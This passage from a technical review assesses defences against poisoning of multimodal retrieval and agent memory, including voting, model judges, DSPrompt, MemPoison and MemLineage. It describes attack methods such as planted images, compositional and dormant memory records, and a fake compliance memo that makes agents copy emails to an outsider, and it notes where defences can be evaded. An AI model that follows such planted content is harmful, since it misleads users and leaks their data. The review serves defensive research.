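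Results from Ha and colleagues suggest that a poisoned pair is less effective when it competes with genuine evidence. On WebQA, where the generator received two items per question, an attacker with access to the retriever got the poisoned pair retrieved 99.8% of the time, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 23.0% of the time. On MMQA, where the generator received one item, the figures were 88.8% and 56.8%. They attribute the difference to the genuine item that often accompanies the poisoned one on WebQA. However, the two question sets also use different scoring rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of items the generator receives.

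Stopping the attack doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the attack on every question, answers based on five pages had a similarity to the truth of between 0.54 and 0.58, close to the score of about 0.53 that SmolVLM got when it received only an unaltered, irrelevant page. A longer list can also include poisoned items that a shorter one would leave out. On GME, for example, the universal page sometimes reached the top five but never ranked first.

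### Answering from each item separately and voting

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into groups. The model answers the question from each group separately, and the system combines the answers by either keeping the most common keywords or averaging the probabilities for each next word. If only a few passages are corrupt, they can affect only a few of the answers. Free-text answers are hard to combine because they can name the same thing differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha".

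This argument does not depend on the items being text. Voting should work as well against an edited photograph as against a perturbed page, because it doesn't matter how the image misleads the model. It should also limit the effect of a hub image, which fills only one place in the retrieved list. Shereen and colleagues say majority voting would easily detect their attack because it adds only one image, but they did not test this.

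Using voting to protect image collections may be harder than they suggest, because it needs several genuine items that each contain the answer, and in their AI collection exactly one page was relevant to each question. The table applies a simple vote to the pump example, with five retrieved images and invented numbers.

| Retrieved images | Votes for red | Votes for blue | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
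| 3 genuine, 1 poisoned, 1 irrelevant | 3 | 1 | 1 | Red |
| 1 genuine, 1 poisoned, 3 irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |
| 1 poisoned, 4 irrelevant | 0 | 1 | 4 | Blue |
| 1 genuine, 3 poisoned, 1 irrelevant | 1 | 3 | 1 | Blue |

The second row is the typical case for that AI collection. Requiring at least two items to agree before the system answers would prevent the false answer in the second and third rows, but it would also withhold the true one. An attacker who only wants to stop people getting answers would then succeed. This kind of voting would work better on the collection of restaurant reports, which has an average of 2.5 relevant pages per question.

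Agent memory is probably the worst case, because a user photographs Tuesday's lunch only once, so a majority vote can't correct an altered picture. Answering from each group separately also fails on questions that need two items together, as many in WebQA do. The method requires one generator call per group, and Shereen and colleagues note that it reduces accuracy on unpoisoned data even for text.

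### Clustering and the model's own knowledge

TrustRAG is another defence for text, designed to protect against attackers who control many documents. As Shereen and colleagues describe it, the first stage filters documents using K-means clustering, which groups items with similar vectors, and ROUGE, which measures how many words two texts share. The second stage combines the remaining documents with information the language model learned in training.

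The first stage assumes that documents planted for the same question resemble one another. A single poisoned image has no other planted images to resemble. Five pairs planted for one question might form a cluster, but so might five legitimate photographs of pump 4, and medical scans of the same body part cluster tightly without any attack. ROUGE can't compare photographs, though an operator could apply it to their captions.

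The second stage works only if the model can answer the question without retrieved evidence. Ha and colleagues kept only the questions that two generators both got wrong without such evidence, which left 125 of 229 questions from MMQA and 1,261 of 2,511 from WebQA. So for about half of the questions in these public sets, neither model could have corrected a false picture. The share would surely be much higher for questions about a company's own equipment, since people build private collections to hold facts that models haven't learned. Even a generator that can answer correctly on its own may not do so when it retrieves an edited picture. In the Vis-Poison tests, such generators usually followed the picture.

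### Using a model as a judge

A judge is a second model that reviews the system's output. Shereen and colleagues asked vision-language judges three yes-or-no questions: whether the retrieved images could help answer the user's question, whether the answer agreed with the images, and whether it was relevant to the question. The table shows the average approval for the white-box attack on chosen questions, where 1 means the judge always approved.

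| Judge | Images relevant | Answer agrees with images | Answer relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| SmolVLM | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Two of the three judges rejected nearly every poisoned result, which is much better than any of the filters above. But the study doesn't report how often the judges approved unpoisoned pages, and a judge that rejected everything would get the same scores.

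The attack was also easy to judge, because the attacker started from a page irrelevant to every question and a judge only had to notice the irrelevance. A photograph of pump 4 with its valve recoloured blue should pass all three tests: the image is relevant, the answer "blue" agrees with it, and "blue" answers the question. The tests check whether the question, image and answer fit together, not whether the image is accurate.

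### Checks on what an agent remembers

Bouzidi and colleagues tested five defences against LUCID on four memory systems, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. They used the version of the attack in which an altered picture arrives on a new topic. None of the four systems rejected or merged any of the altered records when saving them. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each system, with means computed from the rows.

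| Defence | AUGUSTUS | MuRAG | NGMemory | UniversalRAG | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| Blur the picture | 18.8% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Compress it as a JPEG | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Language model judges the caption | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| Caption-drift filter | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 18.8% | 32.8% |
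| Anomaly score at retrieval | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% |

Each system again seems to have faced only 16 questions, so blur beat compression by two questions out of 64.

Blur and compression, which do not come from text RAG, alter the pixels and weaken the noise before a model writes the caption. The systems still retrieved the altered record at least 81% of the time, so these defences seem to help by making the description of the picture more accurate. The attack may not have caused all of the remaining successes, because the planted answer was "yes" in two of the four kinds of test question. Neither defence would help against a picture that is visibly false.

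Using a language model to judge captions made no difference, because the model received the caption without the image, and a caption such as "a bowl of sliced fruit" contains nothing suspicious.

The caption-drift filter drops a caption if a word-overlap score falls below a set level. It blocked 17 of 20 planted captions but protected only UniversalRAG, where retrieval of the altered record fell from 93.8% to 18.8%. The graph-based systems, AUGUSTUS and NGMemory, could still find the record through the conversation text. MuRAG, which keeps a flat list, stayed just as exposed. These three systems keep the original picture and pass it to the generator, so removing the caption removes only part of the attack.

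The anomaly-score defence discards retrieved records that aren't similar enough to the question. Attackers choose planted records that match the question, so the defence tends to keep them. It made little difference to the attack and lowered the F1 score for ordinary questions by 0.09.

### Which assumptions hold for images

The table first lists the defences that failed, then those that stopped some attacks. It ends with two defences that none of these studies tested on images.

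| Defence | Assumption | Does it hold for images? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Poisoned text reads unnaturally | No. Pages have no separate text, and false captions are fluent | Failed. It caught nothing when Ha and colleagues applied it to answers |
| Rewording the question | The attack depends on exact wording | Mostly no | Failed in three studies, apart from a small test on ColPali |
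| Comparing caption and picture | False captions fit their pictures badly | No | Failed against Ha and colleagues and *Hidden in the Metadata* |
| Language model judging captions | A false caption looks wrong by itself | No | Failed on all four memory systems |
| Anomaly score at retrieval | Planted records match the question badly | No | Failed, and made ordinary answers worse |
| Caption-drift filter | Removing the caption removes the attack | Only in some memory systems | Protected one system of four |
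| Retrieving more items | Genuine items outnumber poisoned ones | Yes for one planted image, no for several | Stopped perturbed pages with one generator. Evidence on false photographs is weaker |
| Vision-language judge | Poisoned items don't fit the question | Yes for irrelevant pages, no for relevant false pictures | Two judges of three caught the attack, with no figures for false alarms |
| RobustRAG | Most retrieved items are genuine, and several hold the answer | Often no, where only one page or photograph holds it | Untested |
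| TrustRAG | Planted items resemble one another, and the model knows the answer | Mostly no for one image and a private collection | Untested |

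## Defences that check images, embeddings and where memories came from

The defences in this section do not alter the pixels, unlike blurring and compression. They act when the system searches the store, when the generator answers, or when an agent saves or recalls a record.

### Making the retriever less sensitive to perturbations

DSPrompt, published in August 2026, tries to make a retriever less sensitive to adversarial perturbations without retraining it. The operator freezes the image and text encoders and adds soft prompts, which are learned vectors that sit among the encoder's tokens like extra words. At each layer, these vectors take part in the computation and the encoder then discards them. Their number grows with depth:

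m_ℓ = 2^(⌈3ℓ/L⌉ − 1)

where m_ℓ is the number of vectors in layer ℓ and L is the number of layers. A 12-layer encoder gets one vector in each of the first four layers, two in each of the next four and four in each of the last four, or 28 in all. Most of them go in the deepest layers because that is where the encoder settles how well a picture and a text match.

Training sets an attacker against the defence. For each question, the simulated attacker makes two false image-text pairs. It picks whichever false text the current retriever ranks highest, then perturbs a picture in 20 steps, with a budget of about 13/255. The defender then adjusts the soft prompts to lower

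L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/t) / ( exp(s(q, d⁺)/t) + Σ exp(s(q, d)/t) ) ]

Here s is the retriever's similarity score and d⁺ is the genuine item that the original retriever ranked first. The sum runs over the false pairs and the genuine items for other questions. The constant t is 0.07, which magnifies small differences in score. In one test, poisoned pairs had an average similarity of 0.68 to the questions before the defence, against 0.67 for the clean collection. After the defence, the averages were 0.53 for poisoned pairs and 0.64 for the clean collection. With one genuine item and one false item at these average scores, the fraction inside the logarithm rises from 0.46 before the defence to 0.83 after it.

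Two more terms limit side effects. One repeats the matching in reverse, from items to questions, to discourage hubs. The other penalises the encoder for moving questions and genuine items away from their original vectors.

*DSPrompt* tests the defence on three published attacks: the class attack of Zhang and colleagues in *PoisonedEye*, the globalized attack of Ha and colleagues, and the clean-label attack of Liu and colleagues. Only the class attack resembles the simulated attacks used in training. The table also shows results for re-matching, the defence adapted from RoCLIP. The last column is the share of answers under attack that matched the same system's answers from a clean store.

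| Attack | Questions | ASR, no defence | ASR, re-matching | ASR, DSPrompt | Answers unchanged, DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Places365 | 81.2% | 26.0% | 6.7% | 93.2% |
| Class | ImageNet | 62.7% | 32.3% | 4.4% | 95.4% |
| Globalized | WebQA | 87.0% | 38.0% | 0.6% | 80.2% |
| Clean-label | InfoSeek | 60.0% | 58.0% | 12.0% | 70.0% |

On Places365 and ImageNet, the defence left nearly every answer that the attack did not capture unchanged. On WebQA, the attack almost never worked, yet about 19% of answers differed from the clean system's. A poisoned pair reached the top three for only 0.56% of questions, so the altered retriever probably caused most of those changes by returning different items. The measure compares answers with the clean system's and not with the correct ones, so it does not show whether the changed answers were worse. The InfoSeek row is based on 50 questions.

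The defence also slows the system more than its design suggests. In the researchers' own tests, the average time per question rose from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds, compared with 11.1 seconds for re-matching. They argue that searching itself takes no longer than before, because the system can compute the stored vectors in advance. An operator would also have to recompute the vectors of everything in the store.

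The main gap in the evidence is the lack of a test against an attacker who knows about the defence. The test poisons came from the original attacks, with their original settings. An attacker who had the learned prompts could run the same optimisation on the defended encoder, as the simulated attacker does in training, but the study doesn't report how often that would succeed. Re-matching had a harder test, because the class attack included the extra term designed to defeat it. Some of the difference between the two defences' results may therefore come from the choice of attack.

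DSPrompt also relies on the assumption that a poisoned item scores well only because of its perturbation, but the edited photographs that Liang and colleagues used really do match the question. A retriever trained to preserve legitimate rankings should therefore still return them. The tests could not have shown any effect on such pictures, because the generator received only the captions of the retrieved items.

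It is also unclear what the soft prompts learned. The false texts in training contained the attacker's answer, often with a command to give it, and so did the texts in at least some of the test attacks. DSPrompt alters both the text encoder and the image encoder, and the study doesn't separate their effects. DSPrompt might work partly by ranking texts that read like commands lower, which would not help against a false caption that reads like any other.

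### Re-matching pictures with their captions

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced RoCLIP, a training method that breaks the link between a poisoned picture and its caption by matching pictures with captions from a pool. It cut the success rate of targeted poisoning to 12.5% and of backdoor attacks to zero, though defending against many poisons reduced performance somewhat.

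An operator who uses a ready-made retriever cannot control its training, so *DSPrompt* applies the same principle at search time, re-ranking the retrieved candidates by how well picture and text agree. On the class attack, this did better than the 38.11% reduction in the earlier study. On the clean-label attack, it did almost nothing, and a poisoned pair still reached the top three for every question. This is expected because the clean-label attacker starts from a picture that fits the false text. A false picture made to match its caption should pass this check too.

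IRAG, another defence from 2026, combines image-text matching with what its developers call hazard separation, and compares several references for each question. *DSPrompt* describes IRAG as a rival but did not run it, so the two have no common results. It criticises IRAG for needing several redundant references per question. If so, IRAG would have the same weakness as majority voting when a store holds only one photograph of pump 4.

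### Choosing which source to believe

Another approach is to assume that some retrieved evidence will be false and decide how much of it to use. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called QIMG-7, which has 110 factual questions. The retrieved pictures for each question are either clean or polluted in one of seven ways, including a false caption, a picture of the wrong subject, false words written into the image and an edit that changes what the scene shows. Combining these eight picture conditions with clean and polluted text gives 16 versions of each question.

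One defence has the model answer three times: from its own knowledge, from the retrieved text alone, and from the text and picture together. A resolver model then receives the three answers, the text, and the picture's caption and source, but not the picture itself. In the best variant, Field-Selector, the resolver rates the text and proposes one of the answers. If it rates the text as conflicting, weak or suspicious, a fixed rule discards everything retrieved and uses the model's own answer. A simpler variant, TextTrust, ignores pictures.

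The next table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well trusted evidence supported it.

| Method | Clean text | Polluted text |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Text and picture, no defence | 0.908 | 0.490 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 |

The defence recovers most of the loss, but mainly by ignoring what the system retrieved. When the text was polluted, Field-Selector fell back on the model's own knowledge 98.9% of the time. This works for questions about well-known people and events, which the model answered correctly fairly often without help. Like TrustRAG, it doesn't work for facts found only in a private collection. The fallback can also fail on public subjects. In one case, the resolver rejected a false picture but chose an answer with wrong biographical details, and the judge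 still marked that answer as fully supported.

Field-Selector's performance also depends on the resolver. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it scored 0.255 on polluted text, compared with 0.376 for no defence. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it did much better on polluted text, but its score on clean text dropped from 0.845 to 0.611.

QIMG-7 provides little evidence about false pictures. With clean text, polluting the picture changed the average score by at most 2.6 points, because the text usually held the answer. In the Vis-Poison tests, the picture was the only evidence and usually decided the answer. The resolver cannot detect a false picture in that situation. If the text doesn't mention the valve's colour, only the answer based on the photograph will name one, and a caption reading "pump 4, front view" gives no reason to doubt it. Eletter and colleagues used fixed attacks and did not test an attacker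 who writes false text to earn a good rating.

### Checking records as an agent saves them

Agent memory can also be defended when a record is saved. The evidence here is all from text. The *MemPoison* benchmark (Gao and colleagues, July 2026) contains 1,227 cases in three groups. In direct attacks, one record contains the whole falsehood. In compositional attacks, the attacker spreads the falsehood over several records that each look harmless. In dormant attacks, a record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as a month-end report.

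The figures below are the share of cases in which the agent later gave the attacker's answer, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Direct | Compositional | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check on saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judge on saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
| Prompt-injection classifier | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
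| Weighting sources by reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Three defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

All of these kept accuracy on clean tasks within about 1.5 points of the undefended 94.4%.

The consistency check weakens most clearly. It prevented about 89% of the direct corruption, 56% of the compositional and 64% of the dormant. Sanitisation and the injection classifier follow a similar pattern. The reason is simple enough: a check that reads one record at a time can't detect harm that arises only when the agent combines several, or only under a condition that hasn't yet occurred. The language model judge held up better than this explanation suggests. It prevented about 75% of dormant corruption, slightly more than of direct corruption, so its weak point is compositional attacks. (Dormant attacks also start from a higher base, which makes the raw percentages look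 worse.)

Weighting sources, by contrast, barely affects a single false record but cuts compositional attacks by two thirds, probably because these attacks fail if any one piece is missing from the results. These opposite effects are some reason to combine defences that act at different stages, as in the last row.

The groups also apply to pictures, although none of the cases used one. Suppose an attacker adds a genuine photograph of pump 5, which has a blue valve, and later a note that the number plates on pumps 4 and 5 were once swapped. Neither item is an obvious lie, but together they could lead an assistant to answer "blue". A direct attack is not necessarily easier to catch when it is a picture. A consistency check needs something to compare the false photograph with, such as an older picture of a red valve. If the store holds that picture, the check will also reject an honest photograph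 taken after the valve was repainted.

*MemPoison* fixed its cases in advance and did not tune them against each defence.

### Keeping the source attached to a memory

When a record's harm shows only later, a system that knows where the record came from can wait to decide whether to trust it until something depends on it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches this history to every entry in an agent's memory. Whoever writes a record, whether the user, the agent or a tool, signs it with a cryptographic key, and the system drops any record without a valid signature from a registered writer. An append-only log also records deletions.

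Signatures alone are not enough. When an agent reads a malicious web page and saves a summary, it signs the summary itself, so the signature is perfectly valid. MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries were in the model's context when it wrote each new one, and passes their status down:

trust(c) = max over parents p of [ w(p, c) > τ ] · trust(p)

Here c is the new record, the weight w estimates how much parent p influenced it, and the bracket is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so the least trustworthy influential parent determines the new record's level. The agent may still recall an untrusted memory for ordinary purposes. The system intervenes when the agent tries to take a sensitive action, such as sending money, and the justification traces back to an external source.

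The threshold matters when an agent summarises its own summaries. In one of the study's scenarios, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each rewriting, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and then 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the fifth record has no parent above the threshold, so the rule treats it as fully trusted. An operator can reverse that default, which causes more false alarms, or give every parent full weight, which marks everything the agent saves after reading an outside page as untrusted.

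Ouyang and Hou tested three attacks in a scripted setting with no live model. Signatures alone stopped one attack, and the full MemLineage system stopped all three. Because the script fixes every outcome, the test confirms that the rules work as written but doesn't measure how often they would work in practice. Evidence from live models is limited. GPT-5.3-codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. On six banking tasks with a deliberately gullible agent, the attack succeeded six times without MemLineage and never with it.

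They assume an attacker who knows the design, and acknowledge that the labels would fail if the attacker tricked the model that estimates influence into giving every parent a low weight. They leave to future work attackers who probe a running system to find its threshold.

The labels describe a record's source and don't depend on its being text, so the same scheme could cover photographs. But it guards only actions, so it wouldn't stop an assistant from telling somebody with a dairy allergy that Tuesday's pasta was fruit. MemLineage also treats what the user submits as trusted, so a photograph would get the user's label even if an attacker had altered it on its way from the camera, or had posted it online for people to download and upload themselves.

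In a shared knowledge base, a record of sources is probably most useful after someone finds a false picture. The operator can then look up what else came from the same account, and which captions and summaries the system derived from the picture.

### Blocking recall

A blunter option is to stop the agent reading its memory at all. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) compared this with five other defences on nine open-weight models. A planted document, made to look like a compliance memo, led the agent to save a rule about copying its emails to an outside address. Three sessions later, a user asked the agent to draft an email.

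Filters on the user's message failed because the malicious instruction arrived in a retrieved document. Small classifiers that checked the document failed to flag it, but judges built on leading models did flag it. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions failed for seven of the nine models. Removing the tool for reading memories stopped the attack completely for eight of the nine, but the agent could then no longer use its memory.

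Even with this defence, three models hosted on Amazon's cloud carried out the attack in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs in a further test, because the original document was still in the collection and they found the rule there again. A poisoned photograph stored in both a shared library and an agent's memory presents the same problem, so an operator has to remove it from both.

Leong also found that a model that stores an instruction without acting on it isn't necessarily safe. GPT-5.4 leaked nothing in 40 runs in which the user asked only for a draft, but the attack succeeded in all 20 runs in which the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it.

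### Testing against an attacker who knows the memory system

MemoryDojo, the text-based benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in November 2026, tests no defences, but it does show that passages have more effect when they are tuned to the memory system they target. This was true of all five systems tested. The passages were tuned with GPT-5.6 Luna, but many also had a strong effect on three other models. A defence measured only against untuned passages will therefore look more effective than it is.

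In sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed several kinds of work, the effect faded on four of the five memory systems. On Letta, the attack still affected around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, so a test that ends after a handful of sessions could miss much of the harm.

Deleting only the original poisoned record would leave in place the records the agent had since written under its influence. A system can find those too if it has kept links from the original record to the later ones, as MemLineage does.

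### Guarantees

The results above were measured against particular attacks, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result by more than a stated amount. Such proofs exist for text. RobustRAG, the voting scheme, limits the effect of a few corrupt passages. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the retrieved passages in a way that puts an upper bound on how far poisoned ones can shift the answer's meaning. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) defends the retrieval step and gives a sufficient condition for robustness.

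No published guarantee seems to cover a retrieval collection of images. *DSPrompt* reports measurements but no proof, and notes that the text methods don't extend easily to continuous changes in pixels. MemLineage proves that an untrusted label survives any chain of records whose links all exceed the threshold, but the theorem covers only labels and holds only if the estimates of influence are right.

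A robustness proof for images could assume a limit on how far each pixel changes or on how many items an attacker plants. A pixel limit would cover perturbations but not a recoloured valve, whose pixels change by far more than any such limit would allow. A limit on planted items, which RobustRAG uses, would also cover edited photographs, but only where the collection holds enough genuine pictures of the valve to outvote them.
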